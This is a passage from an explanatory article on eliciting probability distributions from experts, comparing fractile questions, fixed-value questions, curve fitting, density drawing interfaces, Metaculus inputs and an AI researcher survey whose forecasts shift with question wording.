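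But the incentive to be precise is weak. In the bridge example, the expected loss is 4.10 for an honest report of 28 months and 4.14 for a report of 30, a difference of 1%. Even a report of 20 months raises it only to 5.0, and a report of 40 to 5.3. Payment by pinball loss discourages large distortions, but it gives people little reason to think longer about whether they mean 28 or 30. The argument also assumes that the forecaster cares only about the average loss. A person who dislikes large losses may adjust the report to avoid them.

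### Many curves through three points

After the interview, the facilitator usually fits a curve to the answers. Dstl's guide uses SHELF, a set of elicitation tools that Oakley and O'Hagan developed at the University of Sheffield. The software fits several standard families of distributions, including the normal, lognormal, gamma and Student-t, and finds the closest fit by least squares, minimising the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the answers.

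The best-fitting distribution can still contradict what the expert said. In Dstl's example, an expert gives a median of 30% for an unknown proportion, with quartiles of 20% and 35%. The lower quartile is twice as far from the median as the upper one, so the expert's distribution is skewed to the left. The best fit is a normal distribution with a mean of 29% and a standard deviation of 11%. It is symmetric, with quartiles of about 22% and 36%, so it doesn't reproduce the skew.

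A curve can also fit the quartiles perfectly and still differ from the forecaster's belief. The bridge forecaster's lognormal belief has quartiles of 14.3, 20 and 28.0 months, but so do many other distributions. A facilitator could use half of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8.5 months for waits below 20 months, and half of a wider one with a standard deviation of 11.9 months for longer waits, with 50% of the probability in each half. The table compares this curve with the lognormal and with two others that have the same quartiles. The last column shows the expected cost of the $10 million penalty for opening after 60 months.

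| Curve | 5% fractile (months) | 95% fractile (months) | Chance of more than 60 months | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two half-normals | 6.0 | 39.6 | 0.04% | $4,000 |
| Lognormal | 8.8 | 45.5 | 1.4% | $140,000 |
| Log Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom | 7.9 | 51.0 | 3.2% | $320,000 |
| Two separate peaks | 11.7 | 31.8 | almost 0 | almost $0 |

A company that used the half-normals would put aside about $4,000 for the penalty, and one that used the log Student-t would put aside 80 times as much. The forecaster's answers give no reason to prefer either.

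The half-normal curve's density drops suddenly at 20 months, from about 0.047 to 0.034 per month, and the curve gives nearly a 1% chance to a wait of less than zero. A facilitator could reject it for these faults, but they concern the middle and left side of the curve, while the penalty depends on the right tail.

The two-peaked curve would suit a forecaster who thinks the opening date depends on whether a steel shipment arrives on time. If it does, the forecaster expects a wait of around 14.3 months, with a standard deviation of 2. If it doesn't, the expected wait is around 28 months, with a standard deviation of 3. The forecaster thinks the two cases equally likely. The median is still 20 months, but there is only about a 3% chance that the bridge will open between months 18 and 22, compared with 16% under the lognormal. Someone who had only the three quartiles couldn't tell that booking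 the opening ceremony for month 20, based on the median, would be a serious mistake.

Knowing that the forecaster's density curve has one peak would help only a little. A quarter of the probability lies in the eight months between 20 and 28, an average density of 0.031 per month. With these quartiles, a one-peaked curve cannot exceed that density after month 28. The next 20% of the probability must therefore cover at least 6.4 months, which puts the 95% fractile at 34.4 months or later. Having one peak sets no upper limit on that fractile, because the last quarter of the probability could stretch out to the longest wait the forecaster considers possible.

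### Treating the curve itself as unknown

Oakley and O'Hagan (2007), in *Uncertainty in prior elicitations*, proposed treating the expert's density as an unknown function and the expert's answers as data about it. This produces a collection of plausible curves, so the facilitator doesn't have to claim to know which one is right.

The method starts with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. If f is the expert's density and g is a standard curve, such as a normal distribution, the facilitator's starting assumptions are

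E[f(x)] = g(x)

Cov[f(x), f(y)] = σ² × g(x) × g(y) × exp(−(x − y)² / 2b)

The first line means that the expert's density is probably near g. In the second, σ sets how far the density may differ from g, and b sets how smoothly that difference varies. If b is large, neighbouring heights rise and fall together, so the curve has few wiggles. The facilitator doesn't know the best values of σ and b, or the centre and width of g, so these get probability distributions too.

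Each of the forecaster's answers gives an area under the curve f. A lower quartile of 14.3 months, for instance, means that the area up to 14.3 months is 0.25. Areas are sums of heights, so when the heights follow a Gaussian process, the areas and heights have a joint normal distribution. For given values of the other quantities, standard formulas then show how each answer changes the distribution of the curve. The facilitator can draw thousands of curves that agree with all the answers, discard those that fall below zero, and read the 95% fractile from each of the rest. The facilitator might then report that the forecaster's 95% fractile is probably between 38 and 55 months (an invented range), instead of presenting 45.5 as the forecaster's own answer.

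That range would describe the facilitator's uncertainty about the forecaster's belief, which is separate from the forecaster's uncertainty about the bridge. If the range is wide, the facilitator can ask another question where it would help most. If every plausible curve leads to the same decision, the interview can stop.

The method still depends on assumptions wherever there are no answers. The formula allows smaller departures from g where g is small, so if g has thin tails, most of the sampled curves will too. Gosling, Oakley and O'Hagan developed a version for heavier tails. A facilitator who assumes a very smooth curve will also rarely see the two-peaked belief about the steel shipment.

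The basic version also takes the expert's answers as exact. Gosling (2018), in *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions*, shows why this matters with an expert who has a standard normal belief and reports its quartiles, −0.6745, 0 and 0.6745. A Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped with very heavy tails, has the same quartiles, but its 99% fractile is 21.5, compared with 2.3 for the normal.

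Also asking for the 10% and 90% fractiles would separate the curves if the answers were exact. Gosling allows each answer to be off by up to 0.05 in value and 2.5 percentage points in probability. This is realistic, since facilitators often expect experts to judge probabilities only to the nearest 5%. With errors of that size allowed, a normal, a Student-t and a Cauchy curve all fit the five answers. Similarly, adding an error term to each answer in the Gaussian process can only widen the range of plausible curves for any given g, σ and b.

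The bridge forecaster would have the same difficulty. Suppose the facilitator asks for the 95% fractile and the forecaster says 42 months. That is the 93% point of the lognormal and the 97% point of the two half-normals. Someone who says 95% could mean either 93% or 97%, so the extra answer doesn't show which curve is closer to the forecaster's belief.

Dstl's facilitators show the expert the 5% and 95% fractiles of the fitted curve and ask why the true value is unlikely to lie beyond them. Gosling also recommends such feedback, but points out that it cannot make the expert's judgements exact. A forecaster who can't tell a 93% chance from a 97% chance may well approve both curves.

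### Which format gives better answers?

Two direct comparisons of fractile and fixed-value questions seem to contradict each other. *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (Abbas, Budescu and colleagues, 2008) found that fixed values were better, while *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) found strong evidence in favour of fractiles.

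Abbas and colleagues used a probability wheel, a disc with a coloured sector that represents a chance of winning. In the fractile method, the sector stays the same size and the person looks for a value that makes a bet on the uncertain quantity as attractive as a bet on the wheel. In the fixed-value method, the value stays the same and the person judges its probability. The fixed-value method did slightly but consistently better on three measures. People's answers were more often monotonic, meaning that the cumulative probability never fell as the value rose, and the fractiles calculated from them were more accurate and more precise. It was also slightly faster, and most participants preferred it.

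Ferretti and colleagues found a weaker advantage for fixed values. They gave 110 students ten questions about facts such as the area of Italy, and analysed nine of them. About half of the true answers fell outside the students' 90% ranges, when only a tenth should have. Fixed values reduced these misses slightly, but chance could explain the difference (p = 0.07). Ferretti and colleagues think the benefit was small because the students in both groups began by naming their own lowest and highest possible values, so the fixed values divided up a range that was already too narrow.

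Another weakness of their procedure was that it placed the fixed values at 10%, 50% and 90% of the way along each student's range. For the bridge forecaster, who gave a range of 0 to 80 months, those points would be 8, 40 and 72 months, and the honest answers would be about 3%, 92% and 99%. Students in the fixed-value group never stated a median, so Ferretti and colleagues calculated one by drawing straight lines between such points. That method would give the forecaster a median of 24.9 months instead of 20. Such errors may help explain why students in the fixed-value group wanted to bet on one side of their median in 55% of cases, compared with 42% in the fractile group.

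Zhu and colleagues asked 1,147 people forecasting questions across five surveys, such as what the exchange rate of the dollar against the rouble would be on a particular date. In the fractile format, people gave values for the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. In the other format, they divided 100% among five bins. The questions came in five sets of six, and everyone answered two of the sets in both formats, once in the first survey and once in the last.

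| Measure | Fractiles | Bins |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between questions in a set (Cronbach's alpha) | 0.54 to 0.76 | 0.06 to 0.56 |
| Correlation between a person's accuracy in the first and last surveys | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Share of variation in accuracy that scores on other surveys explained | 66% | 17% |

Cronbach's alpha is high when people who do well on one question also tend to do well on the others. In the first survey it averaged 0.63 for fractiles and 0.34 for bins. A researcher would need about 20 bin questions to match the reliability of six fractile questions, according to the standard formula for how reliability changes with test length.

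These large differences are in how well the scores identify skilled forecasters. Abbas and colleagues asked a different question, whether the stated fractiles were accurate, so both results can be right.

The scoring also favoured fractiles for a reason that has little to do with belief. Suppose two people are sure that the rouble will trade between 85 and 90 to the dollar, but one expects 86 and the other 89. In the bin format, both put all their probability in the same bin and get identical scores. In the fractile format, their answers differ and the more accurate person scores better. In simulations, Zhu and colleagues found that bin scores bunched together when outcomes were close to what people expected. When an outcome was far from expectations, only poor forecasters who had put extreme probabilities in the right bin could get a perfect score, and such lucky successes make past scores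 a worse guide to future ones.

The study can't show which format was more accurate, because each had its own score. *Coherence and Consistency of Investors' Probability Judgments* raises the same problem with measures of calibration, and addresses it by having the same people judge the same stocks in both formats. The choice of score can matter even within a single format. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (2025) applied five measures to 6,864 expert estimates from 49 studies and found that the measures behaved differently.

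The tasks differed too. Abbas and colleagues asked about one value at a time, while Zhu and colleagues had people fill several bins at once. Any set of bins tends to draw people towards equal shares, so a poor result for five bins is weak evidence against a single question about a single value.

The full preprint of *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* reports more errors and more signs of confusion with fractiles than with fixed values. Some people gave their five fractile values in descending order, and others gave values that rose and then fell, as if they were drawing a bell curve. Abbas and colleagues also found that fractile answers were more often out of order. So fractile questions look like the better choice for finding good forecasters, provided that the software rejects impossible answers, while fixed values look safer for getting a usable answer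 from someone with no training. Neither study compared fractiles with placing balls in bins.

### Seventeen years' difference in a survey of AI researchers

The effect of the format can be much larger outside the laboratory. The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed researchers about when AI will reach various milestones. One is high-level machine intelligence, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The questionnaire from AI Impacts (2022) has two versions of the question. In one, respondents give the number of years until there is a 10%, 50% and 90% probability that such machines exist. In the other, they give the probability that the machines will exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. In both versions, respondents are told to assume that science continues without major disruption.

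The 2023 edition had 2,778 respondents, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports 1,714 answers to this question. The survey assigned the versions at random, so the two groups should have held much the same beliefs on average. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), report that the group asked for years put a 50% chance at 17 years, while the group asked for probabilities put it at 34. The 2023 edition is the newest with published results. In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* described the results of the 2024 edition as "coming soon".

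Much has happened in AI since October 2023, and the forecasts are out of date, but the gap between the formats is still informative. The gap also appeared in 2016 and 2022, when naming the years again produced later forecasts. The survey's headline forecast, which combines both groups, moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023. That attracted attention as a sign that experts had changed their minds, and the comparison was fair because both editions mixed the formats. But a newspaper that compared a fractile survey from one year with a fixed-value survey from another could have reported a larger shift even if nobody had changed their mind.

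People's tendency to spread probability equally across the options can't explain the gap between 17 and 34 years. If people shift their answer to each probability question towards 50%, the year at which they would say exactly 50% doesn't change. If they instead think of four periods (the first 10 years, the next 10, the 20 after that and everything later), equal shares would put half the probability in the first 20 years. Someone whose belief was centred on 17 years would then move towards 20, still far short of 34.

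Another possibility is that the fractile version wrongly assumes everyone expects the probability to reach 90% eventually. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that such machines will never exist has no such year to give, but can easily answer the other version by giving low probabilities for all three dates. People who answer the fractile version may also start from the near date they gave for 10% and move too little from it. The survey can't separate these explanations, because each person saw only one format.

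Some of the gap may come from fitting curves. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three answers and averaged the curves to get their combined forecast. Suppose a researcher gives probabilities of 10%, 20% and 35% for the three dates. Their 50% point lies beyond 40 years, the last date they gave a probability for, so it depends on which curve is fitted. An exponential distribution, a simple kind of gamma, passes within one percentage point of all three answers and reaches 50% after 64 years. A lognormal fits equally well and reaches 50% after 73 years. The two curves reach 90% after about 214 and 527 years, respectively.

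The headline forecast for 2023 was a 50% chance by 2047, or 24 years ahead. Combining the two formats keeps either one from deciding the result, but there is no particular reason to think that the researchers' true beliefs lie between the two answers. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends quoting a range of years rather than a single median. The separate figures for the two formats, 17 and 34 years, are even more useful for showing how far the wording alone can move the forecast.

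## What does drawing a density capture?

With fractile questions, the respondent supplies a few points and the researcher chooses the curve through them. In density sketching, the respondent chooses the curve, either by drawing it freely or by dragging handles to reshape one the software provides.

### Free drawing and handles

In free drawing, the respondent places points on an empty graph and the software joins them. *Comparing input interfaces to elicit belief distributions* (Crosetto and de Haan, 2023) introduced an interface of this kind called Click-and-Drag. Respondents click to add a point, drag to move it and click it again to remove it. Straight lines connect neighbouring points, and respondents can draw any shape. The bridge forecaster in the previous section thought the opening date might depend on a steel shipment, so the forecaster's distribution had one peak at 14.3 months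 and another at 28. Five points are enough to sketch that belief: one at the top of each peak, one in the dip between them and one at each end.

A handle interface starts with a finished curve, usually a bell. The respondent drags one handle to move it and others to stretch it. This takes only a few movements, but every answer belongs to the same family of curves. A single bell curve cannot show the dip in the steel-shipment belief. The forecaster might get closest with a normal curve that has the right mean and standard deviation, but that curve would give a 21% chance of an opening between months 18 and 22, when the forecaster thinks the chance is about 3%.

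The family of curves also determines the tails, just as the researcher's choice of curve does with fractile answers. Suppose the forecaster drags a bell curve until its median is at 20 months and its 75% fractile is at 28. A normal curve then gives a 0.04% chance of waiting more than 60 months, while a logistic curve, which looks much the same on a screen, gives 0.41%. The forecaster actually believes the chance is 1.4%, but can't move the handles to produce that figure without distorting the middle of the curve.

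Adding handles lets users draw more shapes, but may make the控 controls harder to use. *Input Controls for Entering Uncertain Data* (Greis, Schuff and colleagues, 2017) compared four sliders of increasing flexibility. The simplest moved a curve of fixed width. The second also let users change the width, the third added a handle for the peak so that the curve could be lopsided, and the fourth added two more handles at half the peak's height to control how pointed the curve was. In an online survey, 73 people tried all four. They rated ease of use at 3.5 and 3.6 out of 5 for the two simplest, 3.0 with the peak handle and 2.6 with all the handles. They were also least confident of entering data correctly with the most flexible slider. The ratings reflect first impressions, because the survey showed an example task but did not require anyone to solve it.

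Swift Centre's *When a question is in Forecasting*, a guide to the organisation's forecasting tool, describes a logistic curve as the default and a "Draw" tab for people who need more control. The forecaster can set the curve's rough position with handles, then switch to the tab, which turns the curve into a drawing, and add a second peak by hand.

### From heights to probabilities

The heights a respondent draws on a screen have no natural scale, so the area under the curve could be any size. The software has to normalise the curve by dividing every height by that area, which makes the new area 1.

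Suppose the bridge forecaster draws a curve with four points: a height of 0 at month 0, 9 at month 15, 4 at month 30 and 0 at month 60. The area under each straight piece is its width times its average height, which gives 67.5, 97.5 and 60, or 225 in total. Dividing the peak's height by this total gives a density of 9/225, or 0.04 per month. To convert the drawing into bin probabilities, the software divides the area over each bin by 225.

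| Wait (months) | Area under the drawing | Probability from the drawing | Forecaster's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 30.0 | 13.3% | 8.3% |
| 10 to 20 | 78.3 | 34.8% | 41.7% |
| 20 to 30 | 56.7 | 25.2% | 29.1% |
| 30 to 40 | 33.3 | 14.8% | 12.6% |
| 40 to 50 | 20.0 | 8.9% | 4.9% |
| 50 to 60 | 6.7 | 3.0% | 1.9% |
| Over 60 | 0 | 0% | 1.4% |

The forecaster put the peak in nearly the right place and at nearly the right height. But the drawing gives a 26.7% chance of waiting more than 30 months, although the forecaster believes the chance is 20.9%.

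Heights are easy to draw because the forecaster only has to compare how likely different months are. The forecaster can judge that month 15 is a little more than twice as likely as month 30 and place the points accordingly. Areas are harder to judge because they also depend on width, especially in long, low tails. If the forecaster extended the drawing from month 60 to month 120 at a height of 0.5, the extra strip would be one-eighteenth as high as the peak and would look negligible. But its area would be 30 out of a total of 255, so it would hold about 12% of the probability. The expected cost of the $10 million penalty for opening after month 60 would then be about $1.2 million, whereas the forecaster's own belief implies $140,000.

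Normalising also means changing one part of the drawing alters the probabilities everywhere else. If the forecaster raises the point at month 30 from 4 to 6, the total area grows to 270, and the chance of opening within 15 months falls from 30% to 25%, although that part of the drawing hasn't changed. Someone who corrects a drawing piece by piece can therefore undo an earlier correction without noticing.

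Swift Centre's tool avoids part of the problem. When the last point of a drawing lies outside the question's range, the forecaster can type in the percentage of the distribution beyond it. The forecaster then states a probability directly instead of judging an area by eye where such judgements are least reliable. Other tools could also reduce the need to judge areas by displaying the probability of any interval that matters to a decision next to the curve.

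### Fitting a bell curve by eye

People who shape a curve with handles have to judge how wide it should be. Newburger, Correll and Elmqvist (2023) tested this judgment directly in *Fitting Bell Curves to Data Distributions using Visualization*. They showed online workers samples of 50 or 200 numbers drawn from a normal distribution. Each person used a slider to move and stretch a bell curve until it seemed to fit, and did this 48 times. The analysis covered 117 people.

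Participants found the centre easily, with an average error of 0.24 to 0.37 units on a 20-unit axis, depending on the chart type. The width was much harder, and the standard deviation of the fitted curve was wrong by 29% on average.

| Chart | Average error in the standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Bar histogram | 32% |
| Boxplot | 31% |
| Histogram made of dots | 31% |
| Strip plot (one thin line per number) | 22% |

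Most people made the curve too wide with both kinds of histogram. Newburger and colleagues call this the "umbrella effect", because people seemed to want the curve to cover all the data, and one participant said they wanted this. A well-fitted bell curve leaves some data out in its thin tails. With boxplots, people tended to make the curve too narrow, perhaps because they fitted it to the box, which contains only the middle half of the numbers. Larger samples hardly helped. The average error was 29.4% with 50 numbers and 28.4% with 200.

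An error of this size matters because, when a curve's standard deviation is 30% too large, the range it shows as containing 80% of the values actually contains about 90%. A forecaster who pictured the delays on past bridges and dragged a bell curve over them might therefore report more uncertainty than those delays justify. This is an extrapolation, though, because the participants had the data in front of them and didn't have to report their own beliefs.

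Newburger and colleagues excluded ten more people who had moved the curve to the right place but left its width at the starting value for at least one whole block of trials. They blame their own training trials, which never required anyone to change the width. In any survey that starts with a ready-made curve, nobody would know whether an unchanged width was the respondent's belief or the default.

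### Copying shapes against the clock

Crosetto and de Haan ran the most direct test of drawing against other methods. They recruited 372 American workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and gave each of them one of four interfaces:

- Click-and-Drag, the free-drawing interface (95 people).
- Sliders, one for each bin (91 people).
- Text boxes, in which people typed a height for each bin (91 people).
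- A curve with handles (95 people).

Crosetto and de Haan modelled the handle interface on the one on the forecasting website Metaculus. They could not get enough detail from the site to copy it exactly, so they used a skew-normal curve, a bell that can lean to one side. The middle handle set the curve's location, and the distance between the outer handles set its width. The curve leaned if one outer handle was farther from the middle handle than the other. Users could add more sliders for fine adjustments. This interface started with a wide bell in the middle of the screen, while the other three started empty.

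Each person saw a small bar graph in a corner of the screen and tried to reproduce it. There were 24 targets, which combined four shapes (one symmetric peak, one skewed peak, two peaks, and an irregular shape made by adding random noise), three numbers of bins (7, 15 and 30) and two time limits (45 and 15 seconds). A perfect copy earned 20 cents. If p is the probability that the person gave to a bin and t is the target's probability for it, the score was

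Accuracy = 100 × (1 − Σ |p − t|)

where the sum runs over all the bins. An empty graph scores 0 and a perfect copy scores 100. When an answer adds up to 100%, every point of probability in the wrong bin costs two points of accuracy, because one bin has too much and another has too little. A complete answer that scores 60 therefore has 20% of its probability in the wrong bins.

| Targets | Free drawing | Sliders | Typed numbers | Handles |
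|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60.6 | 49.1 | 42.8 | 47.4 |
| One symmetric peak | 70.3 | 45.2 | 40.8 | 60.1 |
| One skewed peak | 68.3 | 48.2 | 40.7 | 56.5 |
| Two peaks | 54.1 | 50.4 | 43.5 | 37.4 |
| Irregular | 50.0 | 52.4 | 46.3 | 35.2 |
| 7 bins | 68.5 | 70.5 | 64.5 | 48.3 |
| 15 bins | 61.6 | 52.3 | 43.3 | 46.5 |
| 30 bins | 51.8 | 25.7 | 20.0 | 47.5 |
| 45 seconds | 65.7 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 48.8 |
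| 15 seconds | 55.4 | 38.5 | 33.4 | 46.0 |

Free drawing was clearly best overall, but most of its lead came from speed. Someone with 30 sliders and 15 seconds has half a second for each bin, so many people probably ran out of time. A drawing takes about the same number of clicks regardless of the number of bins. Five seconds into the 15-second tasks, people who drew had reached an accuracy of about 20, while those who used sliders or typed had reached about 3.

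With seven bins and 45 seconds, sliders instead beat free drawing on all four shapes, averaging about 80 against 72. The gap was widest for the complicated targets, at 83 against 69 for two peaks and 85 against 68 for the irregular shape. These results give no reason to prefer drawing when a researcher needs only a handful of bins and can let people take their time. But with 30 bins and 45 seconds, drawing led 58 to 35.

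Everyone did the 45-second tasks first and the 15-second tasks second, and within each half they went from 7 bins to 30. Boredom may explain some of the decline in the table that appears to come from more bins or less time. Comparisons between interfaces may also be unfair, even though all the interfaces used the same order, because there is good evidence that some are more tiring than others.

Crosetto and de Haan counted how often people gave up, meaning that they barely touched a screen and improved on the starting score by less than 5 points. On average, people gave up on 1.0 of the 24 screens with free drawing, 1.5 with Sliders, 4.1 with typing and 11.4 with handles. Nearly half of those who drew never gave up, while every handle user did so at least once. Only two of the 95 handle users gave up on three screens or fewer. Those two averaged 67 for accuracy, compared with 62 for the people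 who drew and gave up on three screens or fewer. This suggests that handles can work for a determined user, but two people are far too few to prove it.

The handles alone should not be blamed, because their users started with a bell that already earned some money, so doing nothing paid them better than it paid anyone else. They also started closer to the target, which left less room for the 5-point improvement needed to pass the test for giving up. Their scores barely changed with the time limit or the number of bins, as we would expect if many people left the starting bell mostly unchanged. But handle users did rate their interface as harder to use, more frustrating and harder to understand than free drawing.

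The biggest limitation is that people copied a target that stayed on the screen, so they never had to work out a belief or judge an area. The target was a bar graph with a fixed number of bins, so they only had to match heights, which is the part of drawing that people find easy. The forecaster who gives 12% to a faint strip beyond month 60 would not make that mistake if there were a target to copy.

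The experiment also didn't include a distribution builder, which Crosetto and de Haan call a crucial missing competitor. Hu and Simmons found builders somewhat more accurate than Sliders, but their memory tests were too different from this experiment for the combined results to show whether builders are more accurate than drawing.

### The temperature in New York

After the copying tasks, the same people used their interface to state their own beliefs. Crosetto and de Haan asked them for the highest temperature in New York City on July 4, 2022, about two weeks ahead, and on the same date in 2042. The scale had 31 bins of 2°F each, starting at 60°F and ending at 120°F. Participants were not paid for accuracy. The results exclude people who left the screen untouched, who made up 3% of those with free drawing, 4% with Sliders, 14% with typing and 20% with handles.

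The temperature on the day turned out to be 85°F. The table shows each group's answers for 2022.

| Interface | Average forecast | Width of the group's 95% interval | People who put everything in one bin | Quadratic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free drawing | 87.6°F | 23.2°F | 0% | 0.530 |
| Handles | 89.6°F | 41.6°F | 0% | 0.507 |
| Sliders | 85.0°F | 55.8°F | 8.5% | 0.472 |
| Typed numbers | 86.0°F | 65.9°F | 6.7% | 0.464 |

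The groups should have held similar beliefs, so the interface must have caused much of the difference in width. For 2042 the intervals were 22.8, 45.6, 55.7 and 72.5°F, in the same order. Each interval describes a whole group, so a wide one can mean that individuals were unsure or that they were sure of different temperatures. The second explanation clearly applied to some people using Sliders and typing, who put everything in one bin. Nobody can know the temperature two weeks ahead to within 2°F, so they were probably avoiding the work of filling in the other bins. The combined answers from these two interfaces also had many sharp peaks, while those from drawing had few.

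The handle group's average of 89.6°F is close to 90, the middle of the scale, where a centred starting curve would sit. Again, the starting curve may have influenced the answers, even among people who adjusted it.

The methods gave similar estimates of change over time, but their estimates of levels differed more. The expected warming between 2022 and 2042 was 2.4°F with free drawing, 2.5°F with handles, 2.0°F with Sliders and 2.9°F with typing.

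The last column applies the quadratic scoring rule, which rewards probability on the correct bin and penalises confidence in the wrong ones. If c is the bin that contains the outcome, the score is

Q = 0.5 + p(c) − 0.5 × Σ p(j)²

Someone who puts everything in the correct bin scores 1, and someone who puts everything in a wrong bin scores 0. The rule rewards honesty. If a person's real beliefs are q(j) and they report p(j), their expected score is

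0.5 + 0.5 × Σ q(j)² − 0.5 × Σ (p(j) − q(j))²

Only the last term depends on the report, and it costs nothing when the report matches the belief.

Free drawing had the highest score, and its lead over each of the other interfaces was larger than chance would easily explain. People who drew put more probability in the correct bin than the Sliders group did (5.7% against 4.9%) and made fewer confident mistakes. They overestimated the temperature by 2.6°F, while the Sliders group was right on average because its large errors in both directions cancelled out.

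A person who knew nothing and spread the probability equally over all 31 bins would score 0.516. Free drawing scored only slightly better than that, and the other three groups scored worse. If all the Sliders users who chose a single bin chose a wrong one, they would account for about three-quarters of the gap between Sliders and free drawing. The scores therefore mostly show that drawing discouraged extreme answers, which is an advantage in an unpaid survey. They are weak evidence that drawing captures the details of what people believe. The scoring rule, like the bin-by-bin error, also ignores how far off a wrong answer is, and there was only one outcome to score.

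### Two sliders for inflation

The trouble with handles may be that people had to manage location, width and skew together on an unfamiliar curve. Gonzalez-Fernandez, Bosch-Rosa and Meissner offer a simpler version in *Direct Elicitation of Parametric Belief Distributions* (2025). The respondent first states the lowest and highest inflation they think possible. A graph then shows a beta distribution, which belongs to a flexible family of curves confined to a fixed range. The respondent adjusts its mean with one slider and its variance with another.

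Two parameters, a and b, set the shape of a beta curve. Once the software has rescaled the range to run from 0 to 1, a mean of μ and a variance of v give

a = μ × (μ(1 − μ)/v − 1)

b = (1 − μ) × (μ(1 − μ)/v − 1)

When a and b are both above 1, the curve has a single peak, and it leans to one side if the mean is off-centre. No values of a and b give the curve two peaks inside the range.

The bridge forecaster could state a range of 0 to 80 months, then set the mean slider to 22.7 and the standard deviation slider to 12.1, the correct values for the lognormal belief. Those settings give a ≈ 2.2 and b ≈ 5.7, with a peak at about 17 months, close to the forecaster's 15.6. But the chance of waiting more than 60 months comes out at about 0.3% instead of 1.4%. The tail is too thin because the curve has to reach zero at month 80.

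The researchers compared this method with the New York Fed's ten inflation bins in a preregistered experiment with a representative American sample. The sliders produced higher average inflation forecasts and much smaller standard deviations. Participants found the sliders easier and more engaging, and the resulting distributions matched their beliefs better on several measures, including their single best forecasts.

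The higher average fits Becker and colleagues' finding that people assign more probability to falling prices when the Fed's scale gives them bins for it. The beta method avoids this effect because each person sets their own range.

The smaller standard deviations are harder to interpret. Wide bins can make an answer look too uncertain, but people who start by naming their own limits, as the Turin students did, can give ranges that are too narrow. The agreement with best forecasts is also partly built into the method. Setting the mean with a slider is almost the same as giving a best forecast again, so the two answers should agree even if the rest of the curve reflects little of what the person believes.

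The beta family has another attraction for researchers, which is that it makes learning easy to describe. Gonzalez-Fernandez (2026), in *Belief Bias Identification*, used beta distributions to study how people change their minds. In a laboratory experiment, participants guessed the percentage of red balls in an urn, chosen from 99 urns with different mixtures. They reported a distribution after seeing some balls, then another after seeing more. If someone's belief is a beta curve with parameters a and b, and they see k red balls in n draws, the laws of probability require a new beta curve with parameters a + k and b + n − k. To allow for mistakes, the basic model changes this to

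new a = γk + δ(a − 1) + 1

new b = γ(n − k) + δ(b − 1) + 1

Both γ and δ are 1 for someone who updates correctly. A γ above 1 means the person gives too much weight to the new draws, and a δ below 1 means they give too little weight to what they believed before.

A full distribution can help a researcher distinguish mistakes in updating that lead to the same best guess. Suppose a person starts with a = b = 9, which centres their belief on 50% red, and then sees 8 red balls in 10 draws. Correct updating moves the mean to about 61%. Someone who gives their earlier belief half its proper weight (δ = 0.5) ends up with a mean of 65%, as does someone who remembers the earlier belief perfectly but overreacts to the draws (γ = 1.8). However, the standard deviation is about 10 percentage points for the person who underweights their earlier belief and 8 for the one who overreacts.

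The full model adds other biases, such as the hot-hand fallacy, which is the expectation that a streak will continue. This was the most common bias among individuals. Once the model included these biases, the group no longer appeared to overreact to evidence. However, the method relies on beliefs being close to beta curves. If a person's belief has another shape, a beta curve will misstate its width, and the model may record the error as a bias.

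### What Metaculus uses

Metaculus has changed its input several times, mostly because a single bell curve limited what forecasters could express. *Me-calculus* (2016) announced the site's first questions about quantities and dates. Forecasters spread a fixed amount of probability over a range, and earned more points for putting more of it on the value that occurred. Metaculus later replaced the normal curve with a logistic one, to penalize forecasters slightly less for outcomes in the tails, and let them assign probability beyond the ends of the range (*Numerical question updates*).

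A logistic curve still has only one peak. According to Metaculus' *New feature*, forecasters sometimes needed fatter tails or thought the most likely values were at opposite ends of the range, so the site let them combine up to five bell curves. Metaculus' current instructions allow up to four. The forecaster shapes each curve with a slider and gives it a weight.

With this method, the bridge forecaster could enter the steel-shipment belief as two curves with equal weights, one for each case. The forecaster could also repair the right tail of an ordinary forecast by adding a second bell curve centred on month 60 with 3% of the weight. Half of that curve lies beyond month 60, so it adds 1.5 percentage points to the chance of a very late opening. This is easier to get right than a drawn tail, because the forecaster enters the weight as a probability instead of judging an area. But the forecaster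 has to think of the belief as a mixture of separate cases.

Metaculus stores a standard continuous forecast as 201 points on the cumulative curve, which divide the range into 200 equal steps. People who submit forecasts through a program can skip the bell curves. The guidance suggests choosing a few fractiles, such as the 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% points, and joining them with straight lines. Every forecast has to give each step at least 0.005% of the probability and no more than 20%. The minimum prevents a forecaster from ruling out any part of the range. On a bridge question with a range of 100 months, each step would cover half a month, so because of the maximum, even a forecaster who knew the opening date would have to spread the probability over at least two and a half months.

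## Are ball-and-bin answers less noisy than fractile answers?

People make random errors whichever method they use. They misread the question, forget part of what they know or type a number they don't mean. If placing balls led to fewer such errors than naming fractiles, researchers would learn more from each respondent and could recruit fewer people. Most of the case for balls comes from Goldstein and Rothschild, who compared the two methods on a task with known right answers.

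### A minute of flashing numbers

Goldstein and Rothschild recruited 619 adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked them to imagine a huge bag of ping-pong balls, each marked with a whole number from 1 to 10. Each person then saw one of six sets of 100 numbers from the bag, shown one every 0.6 seconds. In one set, 41 of the numbers were 1s and none was above 7. A second set was its mirror image, and a third contained ten of each number. The other three each had a single peak, on the left, in the middle or on the right. Each set came in two random orders, so the researchers could check whether order affected the answers.

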